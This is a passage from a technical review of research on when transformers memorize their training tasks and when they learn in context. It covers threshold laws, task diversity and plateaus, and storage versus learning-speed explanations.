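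Networks without attention can also show the effect. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on pictures with random labels. The networks needed about 35 + 75,000/n passes through the data to reach 95% accuracy, where n is the number of images. That is about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels, so it doesn't require the inputs to have anything in common. It did depend on the training settings, and with random pixels it disappeared for larger datasets when the batch size and learning rate grew with the data. Attri and Guth did not identify the cause.

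Their formula also suggests another explanation for the exponent of 0.7. Multiplying the number of passes by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which is a constant plus a term proportional to the size of the dataset. From 3,125 to 50,000 images, the total grows about tenfold while the data grow sixteenfold. Over that range it would look like a power law with an exponent of about 0.83, but for much larger datasets the exponent would approach 1. Nguyen and Reddy's power law covers a hundredfold range of K, which makes this explanation less plausible but does not rule it out.

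In other experiments memorization becomes harder as the dataset grows. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that the number of passes needed to memorize them depended on how much of the network's estimated storage the labels would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of the storage and about 3,100 when they fill half. Limited storage can therefore slow memorization long before the network is full, which makes the effects of speed and storage hard to separate. It probably does not explain Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, since 10,000 labels would fill less than a tenth of their MLP's storage by the rough estimate above.

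### The threshold law

At the threshold, the memorization time equals the generalization time. The first is proportional to K^0.7 and the second to N e^(−β₀), so

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7) ≈ N^1.43 e^(−1.43β₀)

Doubling the context length N doubles the generalization time. For the two times to be equal again, the memorization time must also double. It grows only as K^0.7, so the pool size K must grow by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy's full one-layer transformer has a threshold near 10,000 items at N = 100, so the law predicts a threshold near 27,000 at N = 200 and near 72,000 at N = 400. The 10,000 has to come from experiment, because the theory leaves a constant factor undetermined and predicts only the ratios between thresholds.

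Oddly, this means that a longer context, which contains more labelled examples, makes the network less likely to learn to use them. Only one of the examples helps in this task, and the others make it harder to find.

To test the law, Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer, attention and MLP together, at many combinations of context length N and pool size K. With a small pool, the network recalled stored labels but failed on novel items, while with a large pool it succeeded on novel items but failed to recall stored labels. The change was sharp at every context length, and they located the transition point K* by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracy on novel items. K* grew as N^1.41, compared with the predicted N^1.43.

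This is strong evidence for the speed account in this network, because the prediction came from MLPs that had never been trained with a context. If a limit on storage determined K*, it should have stayed the same as N changed, because the number of labels an MLP can store doesn't depend on how many items are in the context. If memorization time were proportional to K, the exponent would have been 1. But the match to within 0.02 is probably partly luck. If "about 0.7" means 0.65 to 0.75, the predicted exponent could be from 1.33 to 1.54.

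### Why some networks generalize and others never do

Because the law contains β₀, each network has its own threshold, set by its random starting weights. Raising β₀ by 0.5 halves K*, and lowering β₀ by 0.5 doubles K*. When the number of tasks is near the typical threshold, networks trained in the same way should therefore end up with different solutions.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with different random seeds on pools of 9,666 items. Some generalized fairly early, few generalized later, and others still had not generalized when training ended after about 450,000 steps.

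The slowing clock explains why there are so few late cases. Suppose again that the MLP's error falls exponentially, with a memorization time of 250 units and a context of 100 items:

| Starting β₀ | Time to generalize, unlimited pool | Time to generalize, this pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 152 | 234 |
| 0.3 | 186 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 227 | 594 |
| 0.02 | 246 | 1,016 |
| −0.1 | 277 | never |

A network generalizes very late only if its β₀ is barely high enough for it to generalize at all. If β₀ varies between seeds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the networks never generalize, 42% generalize within 600 units, and only 8% take longer.

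Averages over seeds can therefore be misleading near the threshold. If half the networks score 100% on novel items and the other half score 50%, which is chance, the average is 75%, although no network scores 75%. Average accuracy can also rise gradually even when each network changes abruptly.

The split is weaker evidence than the exponent for the speed account, because many kinds of competition where an early lead is decisive would also produce a split. Gibson and colleagues found the same split with Markov chains. They trained 64 networks on the same pool of 94 chains, about the threshold for that task. Each network either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

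### How far the law reaches

Gibson and colleagues also attribute their threshold to a difference in learning speed, but they model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions. Training shifts the weight toward whichever circuit currently predicts better, so the other circuit receives a smaller gradient. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the circuit that falls behind would have been better in the end.

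The exponent of 1.43 may not hold for their task. It depends on generalization time being proportional to N, but in their simplified model the time to form an induction head grew as N/log N. Their theory also does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimizers. Memorization time may also depend on N in their task, because a network must recognize a stored chain from the context before it can retrieve it.

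The comparison of speeds also applies outside in-context learning. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. They measured how long networks of each size took to generalize to new problems and, separately, how long they took to memorize an equal number of random labels. Some of the smaller networks had enough estimated storage to memorize the training problems but generalized without memorizing them first. As networks grew, memorization time fell faster than generalization time. Networks began to memorize first and generalize later near the size where the two times became equal, though the match was only approximate, with a consistent offset. Memorizing first also mattered less than in Nguyen and Reddy's task, because it delayed generalization instead of preventing it.

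The theory is incomplete even for the classification task. The exponent 0.7 comes from measurements on one kind of MLP, and the theory doesn't explain it, so a different MLP or optimizer could give a different threshold law. Nguyen and colleagues list deriving the exponent for their own sequences as an open problem.

The theory also assumes that different items have zero similarity. The items in the experiments were random vectors of 63 numbers, which are slightly similar by chance. In a context of 100 items, the target's copy has a similarity to the target of about 1, and the next most similar item typically has a similarity of about 0.3. Longer contexts contain other items that are more similar to the target, so the law must eventually fail as N grows. Nguyen and Reddy have not worked out at what N this happens.

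## When training on more kinds of task shortens the plateau

In Nguyen and Reddy's threshold law, the pool of training tasks affects the outcome only by changing how long the network takes to memorize. But the training tasks can also change how long it takes to generalize. That time depends on how many kinds of task the network trains on, rather than how many tasks of one kind.

Researchers use "task diversity" in two senses, which Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. The first is the number of tasks of a single kind, such as the number of slope vectors in linear regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found in all their settings that raising this number, K, moves transformers from memorizing to generalizing. The second is the number of kinds of task, or function classes, in the training data. A mixture of linear and quadratic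 regression has two kinds, however many functions of each kind it contains.

### Six kinds of task, alone and together

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, studied diversity in the second sense. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of 120 inputs and outputs, using six kinds of task. Four were regressions with ten-dimensional inputs: linear, sparse linear (only three of the ten slopes are nonzero), quadratic, and LeakyReLU (a linear function with its negative outputs halved). In the other two, each input was a list of ten values of +1 or −1, and the output was the product of two or three of them. The network had to work out from the examples which positions to multiply.

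Every sequence used a newly drawn function, so the model had no fixed set of functions to memorize. The experiment therefore measures only how fast the generalizing solution develops.

Kim and colleagues rescaled the loss for each kind of task so that it plateaued at about 1. They counted the plateau as over when the average loss over the last 100 steps fell below 0.8. For each kind, the table gives the average number of steps until the plateau ended, across all combinations that included that kind, with three random seeds per combination.

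| Kinds trained together | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic | LeakyReLU | Product of 2 | Product of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 33,800 | 17,100 | 9,700 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 17,500 | 9,900 | 3,700 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 5,100 | 2,300 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

Networks trained on the product tasks alone were still on the plateau after a million steps, while those trained on all six kinds of task left it within about 3,000 steps.

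Extra data cannot explain the shorter plateau, because every batch held 64 sequences in total, divided equally among the kinds of task. A network training on six kinds saw only about 11 linear-regression sequences per step. It left the linear-regression plateau after about 20,000 such sequences, whereas a network training on linear regression alone needed about 2.3 million. Plateaus also shortened when one kind took half of the batch and four others took an eighth each. Mamba and Hyena, two architectures without standard attention, showed the same effect.

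The most striking case is the word-selection task. Each example is a short list of words followed by one of them, and the network must work out from five examples which word to select. With lists of four words, a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. When Kim and colleagues mixed in the same task with lists of two words, it left the plateau after about 3,200 steps. Mixing in a task about the total length of four words had a similar effect.

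Training on a mixture of tasks doesn't always shorten the plateau for every task in it. Kim and colleagues also mixed quadratic regression with Regbench, in which the network learns the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. This shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench.

### A structure that the tasks share

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some structure and that the plateau is the time the model takes to learn it. Each kind of task combines this structure with different details, and they hypothesize that training on several combinations makes the structure easier to learn.

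The network's behavior on the plateau makes this plausible. A network training on a mixture can already tell from the context which kind of task it faces, and it predicts with the average function of that kind. If the slopes in linear regression average 0.5, for example, it predicts as if every slope were 0.5. It can't yet work out the particular function behind the examples, an ability it needs for every kind of task.

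To test for a common structure, Kim and colleagues trained a network on one kind of task, saved it as it left the plateau, and then trained it on another kind. The second plateau was generally shorter than for a network starting from random weights. The same happened with the word tasks. A network learned to select from four words sooner if it had already learned to select from two words or to add up word lengths.

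The size of this benefit is uncertain because the comparison used the single-task averages in the table, and individual runs can differ greatly from their average. The network saved from sparse linear regression left its plateau by step 7,000, while the average for that task is 33,800. A second plateau somewhat shorter than average could therefore be due to chance. The benefit was also less consistent when Kim and colleagues measured the time to finish learning the second task.

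The common structure is unlikely to be just an induction head, though that is an obvious candidate. Kim and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task, in which the network sees a list of keys with their values and must return the value of one key. Networks that had learned retrieval did not leave the plateaus of the other tasks significantly sooner. Since these networks had trained for at least 50,000 steps, the result also suggests that prior training doesn't help merely by moving the weights away from their random starting values.

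The structure has not yet been identified. Gopalani and Hu traced the plateau to slow learning in the attention layers, but they do not explain why those layers learn slowly or how this relates to the difficulty of the task.

Two studies of simple networks give better evidence that sharing can help in principle. Kim and colleagues trained a two-layer network, without any context, to produce 15 outputs that all depended on the same ten hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in very different ways than when they combined them in similar ways. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, studied a similar network with two outputs. From some starting weights, the network never learned the main output when trained on it alone, but did when trained on both. They describe their analysis of this effect as preliminary.

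### Could the easy tasks be acting as a curriculum?

Training on several tasks may shorten the plateau because the network learns the easiest task first, which prepares it for the harder ones. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that this can happen when a transformer must apply several functions in a row. Training on long and short chains of functions together has the same effect as starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning when difficulty rises smoothly, but large jumps in difficulty bring the plateaus back.

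A curriculum, in which easier tasks help networks learn harder ones, could explain the word-selection result, where one task is an easier version of the other, and perhaps the product tasks, which networks never learned alone. But it doesn't explain why LeakyReLU regression also improved, since that is the easiest of the six tasks. When trained alone, it has the shortest plateau of the six, at 9,700 steps, yet adding another task cut its plateau to 3,700 steps on average.

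The saved networks also provide evidence that order alone probably doesn't account for the speedup. In the regression tasks, the earliest saved network had trained for 7,000 steps before starting its second task. Even if the second plateau had vanished, learning the two tasks in sequence would have taken longer than the 1,900 to 3,200 steps a network took to leave all six plateaus at once. A stricter test would be to train some networks on the tasks in sequence and others on the same tasks together, for the same total number of steps.

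*How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?* (2024) came closer to such a test by comparing three schedules for training on several function classes: one class after another, one class first and then a mixture, and random order throughout. Training on several classes could match single-class training with a ninth of the data, and it produced good predictors for some classes that networks trained on a single class failed to learn.

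For other tasks, however, mixing everything from the start works badly. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, gave small transformers sequences of four five-symbol strings, each followed by its answer, and then a fifth string without an answer. In some sequences the answer was always the string's first symbol, and in others it was always the last. The networks trained on a fixed set of 20,000 sequences, which they could memorize. When both rules were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 networks reached 90% accuracy on new sequences. When one rule made up 90% of the data at first and the proportions gradually evened out, all 100 did.

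The equally mixed networks quickly reached 50% accuracy on new sequences, the accuracy a network gets by copying the first or last symbol at random. Most of them then stayed there while their training loss kept falling, so they were probably memorizing. They struggled to tell the two rules apart, whereas Kim and colleagues' networks could identify the kind of task while still on the plateau. That may be why mixing helped in one case and did so poorly in the other. The two results don't conflict, because Bruijns and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling a pair of tasks and did not compare the pair with a single task.

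Other experiments also give conflicting results about the best training order. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers failed to learn two rules together within 1,200 passes through the data but succeeded when the second rule came after the first. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, networks trained on modular arithmetic problems of all difficulties at once found one solution for all of them, while networks that moved strictly from easy to hard forgot the easy problems.

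### A case that can be solved with mathematics

Kwon and colleagues studied shared structure in a model they could largely solve, linear regression with a single layer of linear attention. Each slope vector comes from one of two Gaussian distributions. Each distribution is restricted to its own subspace, so its vectors vary only along certain directions, some of which the two subspaces share. The baseline is a single Gaussian that covers all the same directions equally and has the same total variance.

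For example, suppose the two subspaces cover 12 directions in total and share four of them. If the total variance is 1, each shared direction has variance 1/8 and each of the others has 1/16. In the baseline, every direction has variance 1/12. The mixture concentrates variance in the shared directions because both kinds of task use them.

The network has a weight λᵢ for each direction i and one readout strength v for all directions. In the limit of infinitely long contexts, each weight grows as

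τ dλᵢ/dt = σᵢ v λᵢ (1 − v λᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the variance of the slopes in that direction and τ sets the time scale. All the weights start close to zero. The shared directions have the largest σᵢ, so their weights grow first, and this growth also raises v. Since v multiplies every direction's growth rate, the remaining weights then grow quickly. The plateau is mostly the time the network needs to learn the shared directions.

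If κ is the fraction of all directions that both subspaces share, the time spent on this slow growth, relative to the baseline, is approximately

(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

In the example, κ is 1/3 and the ratio is about 0.85, so the mixture shortens the slow phase by about 15%. The greatest possible reduction is about 17%, when κ is about 0.17. The reduction is zero if the subspaces share nothing or are identical.

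The derivation assumes that the starting weights are very small and have a special form, that training follows the average gradient in infinitesimal steps, and that the slopes never vary outside their subspaces. Under these assumptions, the time for the baseline is exact. For the mixture, Kwon and colleagues also had to assume a fixed relation between the shared and unshared weights during the first stage, so their result for the speedup is approximate, although it agreed well with their simulations.

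Kwon and colleagues conclude that their model verifies Kim and colleagues' hypothesis. The model shows one way that shared structure can shorten a plateau, but it explains little of the effect in transformers, where training on six kinds of task cut the linear-regression plateau by 95%, far more than 17%. The baselines also differ. Kim and colleagues compared the mixture with one of its own tasks, while Kwon and colleagues compared theirs with a single task that covers everything in the mixture.

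Another problem is that the slopes enter the equations only through their variances, so a single Gaussian with variances of 1/8 and 1/16 in the same directions would train exactly as fast as the mixture. The speedup in this model therefore comes from unequal variances, and mixing kinds of task is only one way to produce them.

The two-stage pattern extends to a real transformer. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a mixture of ordinary linear regression and a version that used only five of the ten slopes. The loss on the five-slope version fell first, and the loss on ordinary regression fell soon after.

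They also proved that, with long enough contexts, the best linear-attention network trained on such mixtures makes the smallest possible error on any task in the span of the training subspaces. A task is in the span if its slopes are a combination of the training directions, even one that never occurs in training. Outside the span, the error grows with the angle between the new task and the training subspaces.

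Ordinary transformers do not always generalize to every slope vector in the span of their training vectors. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on slope vectors of length 1 that all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. Such vectors span the whole space even when the angle is small, but the networks performed well on slopes in every direction only when the angle was at least about 120 degrees. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues' Gaussians are centered on zero, so every slope vector is as likely as its opposite.

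### What more kinds of task could do to the threshold

A larger K mainly slows memorization, while more kinds of task can speed up generalization, so under the speed account both should favor the generalizing solution. This is an inference from separate experiments. Kim and colleagues had no fixed pool of tasks, so they could not measure a task threshold.

If Nguyen and Reddy's law applied to such mixtures, halving the time to generalize would lower the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. An experiment to test this would have to divide a fixed total number of tasks among more kinds, because otherwise each new kind would also add tasks to memorize.

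The inference could fail if the shared structure also helps memorization. A network that memorizes regression tasks also uses its context. If it needs the shared structure to do that, training on more kinds of task would speed up learning of both solutions, and the threshold might hardly move.

The two routes are not entirely separate, either. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) describes in-context regression with models that fill in hidden parts of a sequence. With 20-dimensional inputs, models trained on a million different examples of the task left the plateau earlier than models that saw 100,000 examples ten times each. One model never left it on the repeated data. So more variety within a single kind of task can also shorten the plateau. Partial memorization might cause the delay by leaving less error for the generalizing solution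 to learn from, but repetition could also slow learning in other ways.

Goddard and colleagues came closest to varying both kinds of diversity together. They trained 480 transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 linear-regression tasks, with training angles from 15 to 180 degrees. Networks trained on few tasks spread over a wide angle did poorly even on new tasks from the same range. The spread needed to generalize to every direction also depended on the number of tasks. So more variety, at least in the sense of a wider range of tasks, can make a small pool less adequate. However, all the tasks were linear, and they measured performance at the end of training, not how quickly each solution developed.

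## Telling a difference in speed from a limit on storage

The speed account and the storage account both imply that networks memorize small pools of tasks and generalize from large ones, because a larger pool takes more time and more storage to memorize. Comparing networks of different sizes doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since a bigger network tends to memorize faster as well as store more. The most informative experiments change how fast a network learns one solution without changing how much it can store.

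### A threshold in a model without a race

The storage account looks strongest in a model where learning speed cannot matter. Lu and colleagues analyzed such a model, the simplified transformer with linear attention and no MLP. Leaving out a minor term, it estimates the slopes in linear regression as

ŵ = Γ · (D/N) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

The sum over the N examples, scaled by D/N, roughly estimates the slopes. The model multiplies this estimate by a matrix Γ, whose D² entries are its only trainable parameters.

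Lu and colleagues did not follow Γ through training. They calculated the Γ with the lowest loss on the training sequences, using a vanishingly small penalty on large weights to choose among ties, and compared its error on novel tasks with its error on the pool. With long contexts, plenty of training sequences and little noise, the gap between the two errors is approximately

1 − K/D for K < D, and 0 for K > D

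as a fraction of the variance of the targets. With 100-dimensional tasks, the gap is about 0.5 for a pool of 50 tasks, 0.1 for a pool of 90, and zero for any pool of more than 100.

This happens because a single matrix is limited in what it can fit. In a long context the rough estimate is almost exact, so Γ can fit the pool only by leaving each of the K slope vectors unchanged. When K is smaller than D, the vectors cover only K of the D directions, and many matrices leave them unchanged. The penalty selects the one that discards everything in the other directions, so on a novel task the model loses a fraction 1 − K/D of the variance. When K reaches D, the vectors cover every direction, and only the identity matrix leaves them all unchanged. That matrix is right for every possible task, so the model generalizes because it cannot fit the pool in any other way.

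*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains the same scaling statistically. The model has to estimate how slopes vary in D dimensions, which takes a number of tasks proportional to D.

Learning speed would still not affect the final solution if we modeled the training itself. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training of a very similar model exactly. Its loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so with any penalty on large weights it has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from every starting point. Some combinations of weights converge faster than others, but this affects only how long training takes.

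Lu and colleagues also found the transition in ordinary transformers with two blocks of attention and MLPs. The gap depended on K/D in nearly the same way for tasks of 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and it approached zero at a ratio somewhat below 1. Gibson and colleagues cite this work as a case where the transition seems to come from a limit on capacity.

There are two reasons not to extend the theory to transformers in general. First, as Turnbull and Simon pointed out, a model with linear attention cannot express the full memorizing solution, so that solution never competes with in-context learning. Second, the theory predicts a threshold of one task per dimension, while Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold that was also proportional to the dimension, but at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The comparison is loose, because the two groups measured different things and trained very differently.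 Lu and colleagues trained their transformers repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, with only 4,000 sequences for 20-dimensional tasks, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million. Still, the theory leaves much of a 2,000-fold difference unexplained.

### Four solutions to the Markov-chain task

A better test needs a network that can express both solutions. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, most of them with ten states. They found that the networks' predictions matched four solutions, which differ in whether they rely on stored chains and in what information they use from the context.

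| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Finds stored chains with similar state frequencies and predicts from their tables | Finds stored chains with similar transitions and predicts from their tables |
| Generalizing | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predicts from what has followed the current state so far |

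For example, suppose a pool contains two chains, each with states A and B. One switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. Both spend half their time in each state, so a network that recognizes memorized chains by their state frequencies can't tell them apart, while one that uses transitions needs only a few symbols.

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify the solutions. They shuffled the states in a sequence, which changes a network's predictions only if it uses transitions. They also gave the network a novel chain and compared its predictions with those of the chains in the pool and of an equal number of fresh chains. A network that memorizes makes predictions closer to those of the pool's chains. The results divided the combinations of pool size and training time into four regions, or phases, one for each solution. A weighted average of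 the four solutions reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly.

Gibson and colleagues found the same phases in their two-layer transformer, which memorizes a small pool of tasks first from frequencies and only gradually from transitions. At the task threshold, the competition is therefore between counting transitions and memorizing from frequencies, which is easier but less accurate than memorizing from transitions.

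The effect of network size on the threshold in this task fits both a difference in speed and a limit on storage. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, about 1,000 instead of 64, before it counted transitions. Park and colleagues concluded that the wider network memorizes sooner, since nothing should prevent it from learning to count. But the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wider network also had about 16 times as many weights in which to store chains.

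The same ambiguity affects their result for two-state chains, where even 2,048 chains were too few for counting to win. A two-state chain takes only two numbers to specify, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so 2,048 two-state chains contain fewer numbers than 64 ten-state chains. This makes the pool both quicker to memorize and easier to store.

### Changing the speed of one circuit

Gibson and colleagues used a network with vectors of 64 numbers and sequences of 256 states. They counted the network as generalizing once its second attention layer put an average of at least 45% of its attention on states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. By this measure, the task threshold is about 94 chains. At that pool size, their networks split sharply by random seed into those that generalized and those that didn't.

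A rough count suggests that the network could store far more than 94 chains. Those 94 chains contain about 8,500 free probabilities, and the network has about 91,000 weights. If it can store 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, as Nguyen and colleagues measured for random data, it could use 5 to 11 bits for each probability. The tables don't need to be very precise, because estimates from counting are imprecise too. Even at the end of a sequence, the current state has occurred only about 26 times.

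Gibson and colleagues tested the speed account by slowing down only the generalizing circuit. This circuit, an induction head, needs the first layer to attend to the previous position. They cut the gradient through this attention to a tenth, which does not change what the network computes from a given set of weights. They also trained for ten times as many steps, so that a failure to generalize would not just reflect the slower training. With these changes, the threshold roughly doubled.

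This is strong evidence that a difference in speed sets the threshold, because the modified network can store exactly as much as before. It has the same weights, the same outputs for any setting of them, and the same loss. Yet after the change, networks trained on pools of about 94 to 190 chains memorized instead of generalizing. If a limit on storage set the threshold, the change should have delayed generalization without altering which pools led to it.

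The intervention also seems to have affected only its target. Memorizing from frequencies doesn't require attention to the previous position, and in a check with plain gradient descent, networks memorized small pools as fast with the intervention as without it. The exact factor of two is harder to interpret because the intervention slows only half of the induction head, so the whole circuit may take much less than ten times as long to form. The shift also depends on how memorization time grows with K.

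In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorization by labeling each sequence with the chain that produced it. The network learned a vector for each chain, and the second MLP received that chain's vector along with its usual input. The threshold rose about tenfold, to roughly 900 chains. The network memorized small pools faster but took as long as before to generalize from very large ones.

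The larger shift is weaker evidence than the doubling, because this intervention changes more than speed. It adds weights for every chain in the pool, and the network no longer has to identify the chain from the sequence. Either change could also raise any limit on storage.

A third possible explanation for the threshold is that memorizing from frequencies becomes less accurate as the pool grows, even for an ideal predictor with unlimited memory, because more chains have similar frequencies. Beyond some pool size, counting transitions gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues note this crossing, which may well contribute to the threshold. It can't be the whole explanation, because cutting the gradient moved the threshold without changing the loss of either solution.

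### A second threshold, where storage matters

Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains count transitions at first, then gradually switch to memorizing from transitions, which gives a lower training loss. They generalize first even though they are able to memorize, as the speed account implies.

The switch takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues measured the wait from the sudden drop in loss, when the induction head forms, until the training loss falls below that of an ideal transition counter. A network can't reach such a low loss without memorizing. They found that the wait grows as

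wait ∝ 1/(K₂ − K)², with K₂ ≈ 7,000

K₂ is a second threshold. Below it, the network eventually memorizes, and above it the network appears to generalize indefinitely. Going from 1,000 to 6,000 chains reduces the distance to K₂ from 6,000 to 1,000, so the wait becomes 36 times as long. Going on to 6,900 lengthens it another hundredfold. (Their fit also includes a linear offset, so these ratios apply only to the part that diverges.)

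This pattern differs from ordinary slow learning. If the wait grew as K^0.7, as memorization time does in Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, six times as many chains would make it only 3.5 times as long, and it would be finite for every pool. A wait that becomes infinite at a particular pool size suggests that the network has reached a limit on what it can memorize.

However, the value of 7,000 is an extrapolation. No finite training run can show that a network will never memorize, and Gibson and colleagues note that the training loss was still slowly falling. They fitted the exponent of 2 to median waits from four networks at each pool size rather than deriving it from theory. A formula in which the wait grows very steeply but stays finite might fit nearly as well.

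Their separate estimate of K₂ comes from counting memorized chains. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 below the ideal counter's, a threshold about the size of the random differences in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains. They then extrapolated each network's progress to the end of training. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only part of the pool, and the fraction fell along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but by this one a network would never memorize a pool of 6,000 chains, while by the other it would do so after a long wait.

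A network with a fixed storage limit would keep as many chains as fit, so the memorized fraction would shrink in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of training chains, and never reach zero. If the straight line does reach zero, networks trained on more chains must at some point memorize fewer in total. That would fit a network that has trouble retrieving the right chain from so many, rather than one with a fixed number of slots. But the line may flatten out before it reaches zero, and then networks would still memorize a few chains from pools larger than 5,000.

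### How the network memorizes chains

To find out what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit that does it. They replaced what one part of the network passes to another with its average over many sequences, and kept the connections where this changed the predictions most. The circuit that memorizes from transitions works in three stages:

1. **Encode.** The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
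2. **Pool.** The second attention layer spreads its attention widely and averages these vectors over the sequence. The result, φ, is a task vector, a summary of which chain produced the sequence.
3. **Decode.** The second MLP combines φ with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

The first MLP is necessary because attention alone would lose the information about pairs. The repeating sequences ABAB and AABB both contain equal numbers of A and B, but the first has only the pairs AB and BA, while the second has all four possible pairs equally often. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for its first state and another for its second, the two sequences would have the same average vector. The MLP can give each pair a vector of its own, which makes the averages different.

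The best evidence for this description comes from swapping task vectors. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced its task vector with one from another chain's sequence, and the network predicted according to the other chain's table. The task vectors also contained more information about the chain's identity as training went on, approaching the amount needed to identify it perfectly. Park and colleagues found further evidence of storage in the MLPs. They could reconstruct the pool's transition tables from individual MLP neurons while a network was memorizing, but not while it was counting transitions.

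### What limits memorization

Gibson and colleagues then built a smaller network that contains only the three stages. The first MLP receives pairs of states directly, a plain average replaces the second attention layer, and the second MLP makes the prediction. This network can't form an induction head. For each design, they searched for the largest pool on which the network's training loss still fell below the ideal counter's. They treat that pool size as the equivalent of K₂.

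Adding a second hidden layer to the second MLP, the decoder, raised this limit from around 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the first MLP, the encoder, hardly changed it. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 numbers, which is the number of possible pairs of states. Gibson and colleagues conclude that recognizing the chain is comparatively easy and that the main bottleneck is the decoder's ability to turn a task vector into the right transition probabilities.

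This makes sense, because the decoder has to hold all the tables, while the encoder only has to distinguish 100 pairs, however many chains the pool contains. But the experiment is less conclusive than the one with the reduced gradient, because an extra layer can change how fast a network learns as well as what it can store, and each run stopped after 400,000 steps. The limits also don't carry over directly to the full transformer, where the estimated K₂ is about 7,000 even though the second MLP has one hidden layer. A cleaner test would slow the memorizing circuit without changing what the network can compute. The waits should then become longer while K₂ stays the same.

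The three-stage circuit in the small network can also generalize. When the pool was very large and the task vector had about 100 numbers or more, the network came close to the ideal counter on novel chains. A vector that long has room for a complete table of the transitions in the sequence, and the decoder can read the probabilities from that table. But having room for the general solution is not enough to make a network learn it. With few chains in the pool, the network memorized them even when its task vector was long enough for the table.

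### Which threshold other experiments measured

The earlier disagreement between speed and storage depends partly on which of the two thresholds an experiment measures. Nguyen and Reddy measured the pool size at which a network first generalizes, which Gibson and colleagues had found to be 94. Nguyen and Reddy's test of whether the memorization time is finite concerns the second threshold, because a finite time would mean that the network could eventually memorize the pool.

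The order of the thresholds can also vary. In a network with very little storage, K₂ could be smaller than the pool size at which the two solutions take equally long to learn. Nguyen and Reddy describe this capacity-constrained case and state that the architecture determines which account applies.

The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in linear regression is more like K₂ than like the threshold at 94, because it is the pool size above which networks no longer revert toward the memorizer.

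If the waiting-time law also holds for regression, a finite run will underestimate such a threshold, because a network just below it takes an extremely long time to switch to memorizing. In the Markov-chain task, suppose that runs of a certain length reveal the switch for pools of up to 5,000 chains. Runs that allow ten times the wait would reveal it only up to about 6,400, still short of 7,000. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for longer, its threshold did not move, which is some evidence that the threshold was a real limit and not a result of stopping too early.

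## Whether the two solutions compete or help each other

Nguyen and Reddy's threshold law assumes that the memorizing and generalizing circuits share no parts, so memorization can only slow generalization down. If the circuits did share parts, training one would also build part of the other, and memorization could help a network generalize. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer where this happens. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

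### Telling the strategies apart

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, to label handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. The dataset had 12,800 character classes, including flipped and rotated versions, with 20 drawings and one label per class. Each sequence contained two drawings, each followed by its label, and then an unlabelled target drawing. One of the labelled drawings was always from the same class as the target, but it was generally a different drawing. The labels never changed during training, so the network could either copy the label of the matching drawing or recall the label from its weights.

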